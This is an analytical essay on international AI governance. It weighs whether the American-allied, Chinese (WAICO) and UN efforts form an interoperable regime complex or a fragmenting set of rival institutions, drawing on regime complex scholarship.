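# Is AI governance fragmenting or forming an interoperable regime complex? The scholarly debate

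## What is being compared: regime complexes and the American, Chinese and UN efforts

International AI governance is the collection of agreements, organisations and voluntary codes through which governments try to set common terms for the development and use of artificial intelligence. No single body runs it. Since 2023 the United States and its allies, China, and the United Nations have each created their own arrangements, including a code of conduct for AI developers, a supply-chain pact, a new intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai and a UN panel of scientists. Some scholars and think tanks see overlapping institutions that can work together, a pattern that political scientists call a regime complex. Others see a split into rival camps, which they call fragmentation. Both terms come from older research on subjects such as seeds and the ozone layer, where they are not opposites.

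### Regimes, regime complexes and fragmentation

A regime is the set of shared principles, rules and decision procedures by which states handle one issue. The definition goes back to the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who wrote in 1983 that actors' expectations converge around these rules, so a government inside a regime knows roughly what to expect from the others. World trade has such a regime, centred on the World Trade Organization (WTO). For a long time scholars studied regimes one at a time, as if only one regime governed each issue.

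In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor argued that many issues no longer fit that picture. They studied the ownership of plant genes, from seeds in gene banks to wild plants that might yield drugs, and found five institutions governing it: a 1961 convention on the rights of plant breeders, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a network of crop research centres, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (known as TRIPS) and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. Different sets of actors had created each one, and no agreed ranking determined which rule prevailed when two conflicted. Raustiala and Victor called this arrangement a regime complex, "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area".

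They also expected a regime complex to behave in four ways. Old rules would constrain new ones, because negotiations never start from nothing. States would engage in forum shopping, taking a question to the institution most likely to give them the outcome they want. Rules would contradict each other at the boundaries between institutions. And diplomats, to avoid open contradictions, would write broad rules that each side could interpret in its own way, leaving the details to whoever had to implement them. This last expectation matters for AI because so many of the texts are declarations of principle, and two vague documents can agree in wording but conflict once officials start applying them.

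Fragmentation is the division of governance among many bodies and rules, which may support, ignore or contradict one another. Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, treat it as a matter of degree and use the word neutrally. The opposite would be an arrangement in which every country that matters to an issue is subject to the same rules, takes part in the same decisions and accepts the same core commitments. They could hardly find such an arrangement, since even the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which had 193 parties when they wrote, lacked the United States and Somalia.

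By these definitions, a regime complex is always fragmented because it consists of several institutions with no authority over one another. Someone who calls AI governance "fragmented" and someone who calls it "a regime complex" may be describing the same facts. They can still disagree about whether the parts support or contradict each other.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, applied this vocabulary to AI before most of today's institutions existed. They placed fragmentation and centralisation at two ends of a spectrum, and defined a regime complex as three or more regimes on a common issue, with overlapping members and potentially problematic interactions. They expected fragmentation in AI to last for the time being, and advised watching whether it proved "self-organising or simply inadequate". Much of the later debate is about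 that question.

### Two kinds of interoperability

The more hopeful side of the debate often argues in terms of interoperability, a word borrowed from engineering. *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a policy brief from CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise on AI, distinguishes two senses of the word. Technical interoperability is the ability of AI systems and networks to work together. Regulatory interoperability means that different jurisdictions' rules are consistent enough that complying with one set helps in complying with another.

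Suppose a firm sells software for sorting job applications. Two countries where it operates require a yearly bias test by an independent auditor, and one also requires a published summary. These rules differ, but they are interoperable because the firm can satisfy both governments by running one test and publishing the summary. The rules would not be interoperable if one government ordered the firm to keep every application for two years, so that inspectors could check the software's choices, while another ordered it to delete every application after thirty days. The firm would have to handle its records differently in each country, and obeying one law would not help it obey the other. The software might still connect to employers' computers in all of these countries, so it would be technically interoperable even though it was illegal in at least one of them.

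Rules can also mismatch in more mundane ways, without contradicting each other. A regulator may refuse to accept an audit done abroad, so the firm pays for the same test twice. CEIMIA counts this duplication as a real cost, above all for small firms, and recommends mutual recognition agreements so that an audit done in one country would be accepted in another.

Interoperability is a property of rules, whereas a regime complex is an arrangement of institutions. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the other, because rival organisations could in principle produce compatible rules and close allies could produce incompatible laws.

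### Ways of being divided

If every arrangement is fragmented to some degree, it is useful to distinguish types of fragmentation. Biermann and colleagues identify three, based on how closely an arrangement's institutions connect, whether their core norms conflict, and whether the major actors back the same institutions.

Protection of the ozone layer is their example of synergistic fragmentation. The 1985 Vienna Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol cover the whole issue, and amendments add new chemicals to the list. Not every country has ratified every amendment, so the arrangement looks like a set of concentric circles, with no significant institution outside them.

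Climate governance in 2009 illustrates cooperative fragmentation. The United States belonged to the UN climate convention but not to the Kyoto Protocol, which contained the detailed obligations. The institutions were loosely linked, and some lacked important countries as members, but they did not openly conflict.

Biermann and colleagues use the ownership of plant genes as their example of conflictive fragmentation, in which institutions are barely connected, their core norms conflict and opposing coalitions support them. TRIPS strengthens patents and other private rights, while the Convention on Biological Diversity reaffirms the rights of states over the same resources. Raustiala and Victor drew the idea of a regime complex from this same case, so calling a set of institutions a regime complex does not imply that they are compatible.

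One difficulty in applying this scheme to AI is that its criteria can give different answers. Institutions can have separate members and no working ties but profess nearly identical principles. Analysts could then report conflict based on membership or harmony based on the texts without being mistaken. Biermann and colleagues warn that the boundaries between the types are not clear-cut.

Scale also matters, because the more broadly an issue is defined, the more fragmented its governance looks. Ozone governance looks harmonious only when ozone is considered alone. As Cihon and colleagues point out, the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, to replace the chemicals it was phasing out. For decades, the rules on ozone and climate therefore conflicted. AI has no settled boundary either. Some people hold that it is a bundle of different technologies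 with different risks, which can't sensibly be governed as a unit. Cihon and colleagues find that objection important but not entirely convincing, since governments manage to run energy and environment ministries despite similar problems of definition. Analysts still have to choose whether a pact on chip supplies and a code of conduct for chatbot makers belong to the same issue, and that choice affects how fragmented AI governance appears.

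Henning and Pratt (2021), in *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes*, offer a way to sort the cases along two scales instead of into three types. They drop the requirement that no institution outrank another so that they can compare complexes that have a top institution with those that don't.

Henning and Pratt's first scale, relations of authority, measures how far institutions accept one another's right to make definitive rules. The UN Security Council, for instance, accepts counterterrorism rules written by the Financial Action Task Force, a much smaller body. In their account, sharing information or giving one organisation a seat on another's board does not create hierarchy.

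The second scale is differentiation, the extent to which institutions do different jobs. The WTO, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, for example, have divided the work on genetically modified crops. Where institutions do the same job, states can treat them as substitutes and go forum shopping.

Actual regime complexes vary in both hierarchy and division of labour. In financial regulation, the Financial Stability Board is clearly at the top, with more than twenty specialised standard-setters beneath it. The UN is at the top in peacekeeping, but the regional organisations below it do much the same work as one another. Climate governance has many specialised institutions but none in charge. Biodiversity governance has neither a lead institution nor a clear division of labour.

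Henning and Pratt expect governments to adjust their policies more readily as hierarchy and differentiation increase. They use "fragmented regime complex" for the extreme case, in which both are low, which is another sign that a regime complex can be fragmented. They also expect both to fall when dissatisfied states create a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones, which is known as competitive regime creation.

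AI has no peak institution, so differentiation is the scale that can separate the two camps. The American, Chinese and UN bodies may coexist without much trouble if they do different jobs, but they are substitutes if they compete for the same role. The relevant detail in the chronology is therefore what each body was set up to do.

### The American and allied track

The allied effort began in the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large advanced economies. At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, G7 leaders agreed to launch the Hiroshima AI Process (Arab News Japan, 2023). In their statement of 30 October 2023, they welcomed two of its products, a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. According to the European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), the wider framework also includes an analysis of the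 risks and opportunities of generative AI and joint projects on responsible tools.

Two days after that statement, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with China among the participants. A second followed in Seoul in May 2024. Meanwhile, several governments founded AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of these institutes in San Francisco. Up to this point, the allied track mostly concerned how AI developers behaved and the dangers of their products.

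American policy changed in 2025. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. In February his government declined to sign the closing statement of the third summit, in Paris, and in June it renamed the US safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Testing continued under the new name. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in their Brookings briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, that the centre announced new agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The Hiroshima process also continued, but with less attention. Officials updated its reporting framework that same month, but the texts that G7 leaders adopted at Évian in June did not mention it.

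Pax Silica, the new US-led initiative, instead aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals among partner countries. Its founding declaration is nonbinding. According to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025), seven countries signed it in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Ten more partners joined at a second summit on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The EU was one of the ten, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the step as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. By August there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF.

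Pax Silica's work is mostly practical. Its first large project is a digital platform to speed shipments of semiconductors and minerals, with a pilot at Panama's ports and customs. But the June summit also produced a separate joint statement on AI that touches on regulation. Its 35 signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration, on protecting sensitive technologies. It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

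### The Chinese track

China began its own effort in October 2023, the same month as the G7 code, when President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. In this short position statement, China stressed national sovereignty and the equal right of all countries to develop AI, and called for a larger voice for developing countries.

Two years later, on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Cao (2025), in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, paraphrases the aim as open, inclusive and equitable development and governance. The government issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Xi raised the proposal again that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' portion.

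Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan among the founders and reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica three weeks earlier. WAICO's broad stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

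More governments have signed since. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. If the newsletter account in Mchunu (2026), *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, is accurate, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said in November that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had ratified the agreement. He described the work ahead as practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South, which is narrower than the agreement's language. He also spoke of getting the organisation up and running, so there is little of its conduct to judge yet.

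### The UN track

Both powers have also worked through the UN. The General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI in March 2024 and a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity building that July, both without a vote. In September 2024 member states agreed to the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. Resolution 79/325 established both in August 2025.

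The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to its first report, in July 2026, the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's evidence.

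The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states alongside companies, civil society and researchers. It had no rules to adopt. Six months of consultations beforehand had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, so the difference in priorities was not between Washington and Beijing. The United States took part at working level, through a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

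Participants in a later Brookings discussion were mostly positive about the Geneva meeting, though some found the talk there abstract. They also thought it odd that the panel has a three-year mandate while the dialogue, the only new body in which every country has a seat, is authorized to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

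## The case that overlapping institutions can be made to work together

Defenders of a patchwork of AI institutions rarely find it elegant, but they prefer it to a single world organisation for AI, which they expect to be slow to build, hard to agree on and possibly worse than nothing. Cihon and colleagues made most of that comparison in 2020, using the record of older institutions for trade, the environment and arms, and they also found substantial arguments for a single organisation.

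A central body has more power. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules, so the WTO influences policy well outside trade. The UN Environment Programme lacks that standing. Nobody has to defer to it when two environmental treaties overlap, and disputes over jurisdiction have followed. A central body is also easier to take part in. There are hundreds of environmental agreements, each with its own meetings and reporting requirements, and poorer countries and campaign groups struggle to keep up. Cihon and colleagues thought AI governance was heading the same way.

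But they also argue that a central body would take a long time to negotiate. Governments spent three years negotiating the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and another eight bringing it into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, while the round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. Such talks tend to be slower still when a few states have far more at stake than the rest and when companies know more than governments, and both are true of AI. A central body that turns out badly is also hard to get rid of. It may fail in public and discredit later attempts, or survive without achieving much and block better ones.

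Agreements also face a trade-off between how many countries join and how much those countries commit to. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement chose pledges with few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. If there were several smaller agreements, a reluctant power might sign at least some of them.

Cihon and colleagues could not decide whether forum shopping counts for or against overlapping institutions. Rich countries used it to move intellectual property out of a UN trade body and eventually into the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines got their treaty by leaving a stalled forum for a new one. The evidence on coordination is equally mixed. The secretariats of separate organisations can and do adjust to one another without a higher body directing them, and scattered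 trade agreements eventually grew into the WTO, though that took decades.

They concluded without a verdict, recommending that researchers monitor whether the different bodies' rules contradict each other, whether the bodies take steps to complement each other, and whether anyone fills the gaps. An absence of open conflict would satisfy only the first test, so those who think overlapping institutions can work together also need evidence on the other two.

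### Four jobs for many institutions

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an agency for superintelligence similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear standards and monitors compliance. The UN Secretary-General supported the idea. Within a year Klein and Patrick, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), judged that the search for a single institution had faded. They argued that AI raised too many different problems for one body, that the actors were too varied, and that relations between the great powers were too complicated. They expected a regime complex to emerge and wanted policymakers to start designing it.

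Klein and Patrick base their design on four functions that AI governance needs to perform. The first is to give governments an authoritative account of what AI can do and where it is going. The second is to promote common norms and standards and bring national rules closer together. The third is to give poorer countries access to the technology and a share of its benefits. The fourth is collective security, by which they mean deterring and responding to destabilising uses of AI and preparing for any existential risk from artificial general intelligence.

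Klein and Patrick give three reasons why a decentralised design suits this list of functions. First, the functions are different enough that separate institutions can work on them at the same time. Second, membership can vary with the subject, so a universal body can handle one question, a small group of capable or like-minded states can handle another, and companies can get a formal seat where they are needed. Third, a regime complex can make progress without treaties, which they thought impossible for many AI issues in the near term. Governments can begin with nonbinding declarations and let existing organisations absorb them gradually.

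This approach depends on a division of labour, which Henning and Pratt call differentiation. Two years on, it looks more promising for some functions than for others. Scientific assessment is in fairly good shape, even with more than one body doing it. Participants in a Brookings discussion in July 2026, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, noticed that the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report had arrived at much the same list of concerns, including biosecurity and disruption to jobs. This duplication is harmless and perhaps useful. Collective security is the hardest function and the least covered, which limits how much a division of labour can help. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention since 2014, and in 2020 Cihon and colleagues were already listing those weapons and cyberwarfare among the growing failures of governance.

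Klein and Patrick concede two dangers. First, without an authoritative institution, or even a "high-level conductor", the various efforts may leave gaps, duplicate each other and make it hard to hold any government to account. They would reduce this risk by negotiating shared principles at the start. Second, dissatisfied states may go forum shopping or build alternative bodies that undermine the originals, which they think especially likely between the United States and China. For this they propose wider participation on some issues, and they approved of Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley. That remedy is modest given the size of the problem, since they themselves cite cyberspace as a regime complex in which discord among the major powers led to extreme fragmentation. China proposed WAICO sixteen months after they published.

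### Strengthening a weak complex

Klein and Patrick wrote mostly about future institutions. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, examined existing ones and called them a weak regime complex. Some were linked, as when the G7's Hiroshima process drew on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that researches and compares policies. But the institutions mostly worked alone. Roberts and colleagues object to this where several bodies produce competing versions of the same thing, as happened with AI principles. They accept it in other cases, since diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons, for example, have little need to consult the people writing risk-management standards for businesses.

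The principles had also done little to change practice. Every member of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China, supports fairness in AI. According to Roberts and colleagues, applying that principle to facial recognition means bans in the EU, while China, in the name of social stability, permits systems that recognise ethnicity. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had gone on to work with the agency on the policy tools it proposed.

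Roberts and colleagues trace these failures to two sources. First-order cooperation problems arise because there is no world government, so states can't count on anyone to enforce an agreement and can't be sure what the others intend. AI makes this worse because governments see it as a source of economic and military advantage. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate complained that American export controls were undermining prospects for cooperation. Second-order problems lie in the international institutions that are supposed to help. These have many more members than they once had, procedures that haven't adapted, and mandates that overlap with those of newer bodies. For example, at least four organisations write technical standards for AI, so companies can choose among them.

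An "IAEA for AI" might ease the institutional friction, but Roberts and colleagues doubt that it could work. They see no bottleneck in AI comparable to the small number of physical materials that nuclear inspectors can monitor. They may be ruling one out too quickly. Cihon and colleagues had already noted that controls on computing power would affect almost every use of AI and that its supply is highly concentrated, and the UN panel's figures have since confirmed that concentration. The political reason for doubt is stronger. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and general agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons helped it. Roberts and colleagues saw no such agreement on AI.

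So they would strengthen existing institutions. These could align their targets, share more information, form partnerships and set up ways to resolve conflicts, and governments would create new bodies mainly to fill gaps. They also wanted an expert body that could guide the others towards common goals. They would have liked the UN to provide it but doubted that it could, so they proposed the OECD as a stopgap. Since many countries might not accept guidance from a largely European organisation, the G20 could commission the OECD's work, as it has done on international tax.

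Roberts and colleagues thought it unlikely that several new institutions could be set up by a strong democratic procedure, but in 2025 the General Assembly created both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Neither can make binding rules, however, so the need for coordination that Roberts and colleagues described remains.

Proponents' main precedent is climate policy. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a meaningful global agreement, attention moved from one central bargain to action by local governments and companies as well as states. Proponents admit that AI is more value-laden than climate policy and more exposed to rivalry between states. Climate policy also has many centres, but most of them work from the assessments of one scientific body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It is therefore a precedent for many institutions with a shared point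 of reference, which AI would also need.

### Anchors, hooks and the Hiroshima code

Recent proposals from Washington think tanks are meant to supply such points of reference through documents, without a new authority. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Brookings runs with the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, published a report on "network architecture" in 2025. As Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, the report argued that governments should expand the distributed landscape of AI governance rather than consolidate it, while making sure that every function involves the stakeholders it needs.

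A further draft report, which the forum discussed in April 2026, sorts policy instruments into layers by how abstract they are, and counts fifteen layers in 2025 compared with eight in 2020. It describes the connections between instruments in terms of anchors and hooks. An anchor is an instrument that others build on, and a hook is an instrument that builds on an anchor, often from another layer or subject. The same document can be both. For example, the reporting framework of the Hiroshima process, a questionnaire for AI developers, is an anchor for other instruments on identifying and managing risk, and becomes a hook when someone connects it to the transparency obligations in the EU's AI Act. On this view, the system can be coherent if its instruments connect well, even if national laws never converge.

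Participants in the April discussion named the OECD's AI principles and its definition of AI as the nearest thing to a universal anchor. They also warned against "anchor inflation", since anchors are useful only if there are few of them. One suggestion was to publish maps between frameworks. A map might compare a country's national guidelines with the G7 code, the US government's risk management framework and the main international standard for managing AI, so that a firm could see where complying with one largely satisfies the others. The participants thought that countries were divided mostly by language and infrastructure, not by underlying goals. If they are right, maps would help a great deal, but they would not reconcile the two readings of fairness that Roberts and colleagues describe, because those readings reflect different goals.

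The Hiroshima code of conduct is the anchor that analysts have examined most closely. It lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing systems throughout their life, watching for misuse after release and reporting publicly on what a system can and can't do. *Shaping Global AI Governance* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes two ways in which a voluntary code like this could make laws more interoperable. First, it can serve as common guidance. Companies follow it to show good management or prepare for regulation, parties cite it in contracts, and courts may consider it when deciding liability for harm. Second, governments can write it into their own rules by referring to it, adopting similar content or incorporating it formally. If several governments do this, their laws will share a core.

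CSIS found that the code already overlapped substantially with G7 members' rules and guidance, and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, a journal version of the same study, reports a high degree of interoperability. This is evidence of compatibility, but it comes from the easiest cases. The G7 members are democracies that already shared most of these principles, and they based the code on their existing policies, so a close match was likely. The G7's influence on domestic policy has proved fragile. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* credits the G7's work with shaping the EU's AI Act, Japan's guidance for businesses and the American executive order of 2023, which President Trump has since revoked.

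### One form and two laws

The OECD runs the Hiroshima reporting framework as an online form, with questions that follow the code's eleven actions. Developers answer in a standard format so that outsiders can compare how companies assess risks, report incidents and share information. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the form is also meant to fit with other risk management frameworks. The EU and Japan are a good test of what it could do because their laws differ so much.

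A company that develops an advanced model and sells it to banks in Frankfurt and Osaka for scoring loan applicants would face different rules in the EU and Japan. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, so the company must run a risk management system, keep technical documentation, manage quality and provide for human oversight. Regulators can act against it for skipping a required step even if no borrower has been harmed. (In 2026 the EU postponed its high-risk obligations by sixteen months.) Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no such requirements. Companies are asked to cooperate with government policy, but the act sets no penalty if they don't. Financial or privacy law applies if something goes wrong. But the act lets the government investigate AI risks and advise companies, and CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* suggests that officials could use the Hiroshima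 form when they look into advanced models.

Suppose the company fills in the form once, describing how it searched for risks before release, which tests it ran and what it does when something fails. Officials in Tokyo compare the answers with those of other developers and perhaps send the company some advice. The company copies the same answers into its technical documentation for Europe and adds whatever the form leaves out. A European regulator can penalise it if the documentation is inadequate. The company has used the same evidence for a voluntary exchange in Japan and a legal duty in Europe, so it has assessed its risks once instead of twice, and neither government has changed its law.

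The saving depends on European regulators accepting answers written for the form, which nothing obliges them to do. There is also no saving where the policies differ. Japan has no equivalent to the European requirement for human oversight, so the company must still build that oversight into its European product. One participant in the April discussion would call this arrangement "compatibility" and keep "interoperability" for technical systems, out of concern that an engineering term can make a contested policy choice look like a technical necessity.

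### Who would do the coordinating

Shared documents can't coordinate institutions by themselves. Someone has to keep the maps current, persuade regulators to accept a common form and stop every organisation from declaring its own text an anchor. Political attention can also shift quickly, as it did at Évian, where it moved away from the Hiroshima process. Klein and Patrick had identified the lack of a coordinator as a general weakness of regime complexes. If one is needed, the case for many institutions seems to depend on having a central one.

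Some governments coordinate on their own. California and New York, for example, have worked together on a definition of an AI incident so that reports in the two states will be comparable. But both are in the same country, and they have far less reason to distrust each other than the United States and China do.

The more ambitious answer is that the UN could coordinate the other institutions without ruling them. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a brief from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) accept that the G7 and OECD can move faster on technical standards, but argue that the UN has the advantage of including every state. They propose that the Global Dialogue produce a roadmap to bring the scattered initiatives into one framework. One annex would set up a mechanism for regulatory interoperability, with minimum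 requirements for documentation and disclosure, templates for mutual recognition and a UN platform to help governments use them. Another would map the existing bodies and compare three ways of coordinating them: a council, an inter-agency mechanism and an observatory.

Camelli and de Mooij want annexes that governments can negotiate, but the Dialogue is by design a forum where governments do not negotiate. It meets for two days a year, and the UN gave it no new money from the regular budget. De Mooij writes in NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), published after the first session, that the inclusiveness that makes the UN legitimate also makes agreement harder. The co-chairs of the second session are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas, a much less ambitious goal than a roadmap with annexes.

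A smaller role for the UN may be more realistic. One speaker at the July discussion, whom Tanner and colleagues do not name, thought the UN could most plausibly act as an orchestra conductor, using its existing relationships with other institutions rather than writing new frameworks. The Geneva meeting moved a little in this direction. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports a proposal there for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to connect the various initiatives, and a separate proposal from the AI Governance for Humanity Lab for shared incident reporting and crisis protocols. Incident reporting seems a sensible place to start because governments can agree on what counts as an incident without agreeing on how strictly to regulate AI, and the OECD already has a classification they could adopt.

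Other institutions would remain free to ignore a conductor of this kind, so the regime complex would not become a hierarchy. That freedom makes the role acceptable to governments but also limits it. Patrick returned to the subject in September 2026 at *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI*, a Carnegie event with Scott Singer and Lucia Velasco. The event announcement named two obstacles to the UN's ambitions: the United States and China are rivals, and private companies in fierce competition hold most of the capabilities.

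American policy is the more immediate obstacle. The Dialogue is meant to address the interoperability of national rules, among other things. But the day before it launched in September 2025, the United States told the Security Council that it opposed multilateral AI governance initiatives altogether, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. It did send an adviser to Geneva in July 2026. The participants in that month's Brookings discussion agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to an incident involving an open-weight model.

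## The case that governance is splitting, and what cooperation a split leaves room for

Governments sometimes found new institutions because they want different rules. Analysts who think AI governance is splitting usually cite WAICO, China's new organisation in Shanghai, as an example. Plans for coordination, however, assume that governments want their institutions to fit together.

### Competitive regime creation

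The idea they apply comes from the political scientists Morse and Keohane (2014), who asked in *Contested multilateralism* what governments do when they dislike an international institution and can't change it from within. Such governments need an outside option, another body that would serve them better. If their threat to use it is credible, the existing institution will normally adapt to avoid losing authority. If it doesn't adapt, because nobody believes the threat or because someone with a veto blocks the change, the governments can move their work to another existing body, which Morse and Keohane call regime shifting, or build a new one, which they call competitive regime creation. Donors did the latter when they set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and other bodies that ended the World Health Organization's monopoly of authority over health.

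A new body qualifies only if an institution with established rules already exists, a dissatisfied coalition turns to the challenger, and the challenger's rules conflict with the old ones or significantly modify them. WAICO plausibly meets the first two conditions if the older institutions are the Western-led ones, such as the G7 process and the OECD principles. China never belonged to them, but Morse and Keohane count outsiders too. It is too early to judge the third condition because WAICO has hardly begun work. According to the magazine India's World, its mandate covers capacity building, technical standards, interoperability, open-source software and coordination with the UN. Training officials in Laos doesn't conflict with existing rules, but separate technical standards might.

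In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, which appeared a month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), a mostly Tsinghua University team, read WAICO as competitive regime creation. It would admit any sovereign state, whereas many Western-led bodies expect members to share certain political values. But after comparing the roles WAICO might play, they find that it fits best as "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a position before taking it to larger forums. The two readings are compatible only if WAICO competes with the Western clubs and works through the UN. Whether it is a rival therefore depends on which institution it is compared with.

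Others describe the rivalry more bluntly. CEIAS, a European think tank on Asia, describes a Chinese strategy of parallel institutions and urges Europe to take it seriously. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says WAICO looks like a response to Pax Silica. But Li Qiang proposed WAICO five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, so the dates don't support that explanation of its origin. American moves may still have hurried the signing.

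Even a real challenge needn't end in a lasting split. Morse and Keohane describe how the UN Security Council ordered states to freeze the assets of people it linked to al-Qaida, who had almost no means of appeal. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that carried out the sanctions. The Security Council then created an ombudsperson to hear appeals and later strengthened the office, and by 2013 the process had removed 26 people from the list. That was a case of regime shifting. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* makes a similar argument about new institutions. Because building one is costly, doing so shows that dissatisfied states are serious, which can break a deadlock and lead to more cooperation in the long run. For AI, the equivalent would be Western-led bodies giving developing countries more of what they want to keep them from turning to a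 rival body in Shanghai.

### Beijing's turn to norms and institutions

Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, describes WAICO as part of a longer change in how China seeks influence. China used to gain influence mainly by exporting equipment. Its companies built 5G networks and facial recognition systems across Asia, Africa and Latin America, often more cheaply than Western competitors, and Chinese technical standards came with them. Basu argues that Beijing now also wants to reshape norms and institutions, partly because of its experience with the internet. From the 1990s the United States promoted an internet where information flowed openly and companies and civil society helped run it. China censored the internet at home, but few other countries followed. Since then, democracies such as India and Indonesia have adopted shutdowns and content blocking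 for their own reasons, so a state-centred approach could now appeal to more countries.

Like Guey and colleagues, Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among developing countries and then coordinate their positions at the UN. He is more worried about the content of what China would promote. He thinks China wants global AI rules to mirror its own authoritarian ones, and that training programmes and cheap technology will help make those rules acceptable. For instance, a Chinese company's language model might censor material about the right to protest wherever it runs.

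American policy has made this easier. The Trump administration cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy and left the Freedom Online Coalition, a digital rights body, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, a cyber training body. Basu reads the diplomatic part of the administration's AI Action Plan as an effort to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, with no agenda of its own. If so, the United States has contributed to the split by withdrawing as well as by building a rival camp.

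But Basu doubts that China will win over developing countries wholesale. In May 2026, he wrote that they were using Chinese products selectively and had not backed Beijing's proposed institutions. The signatures on the WAICO agreement have since made his point about institutions out of date. They weaken his point about selective use less, because a government can sign up for training and technology without accepting Chinese views on censorship.

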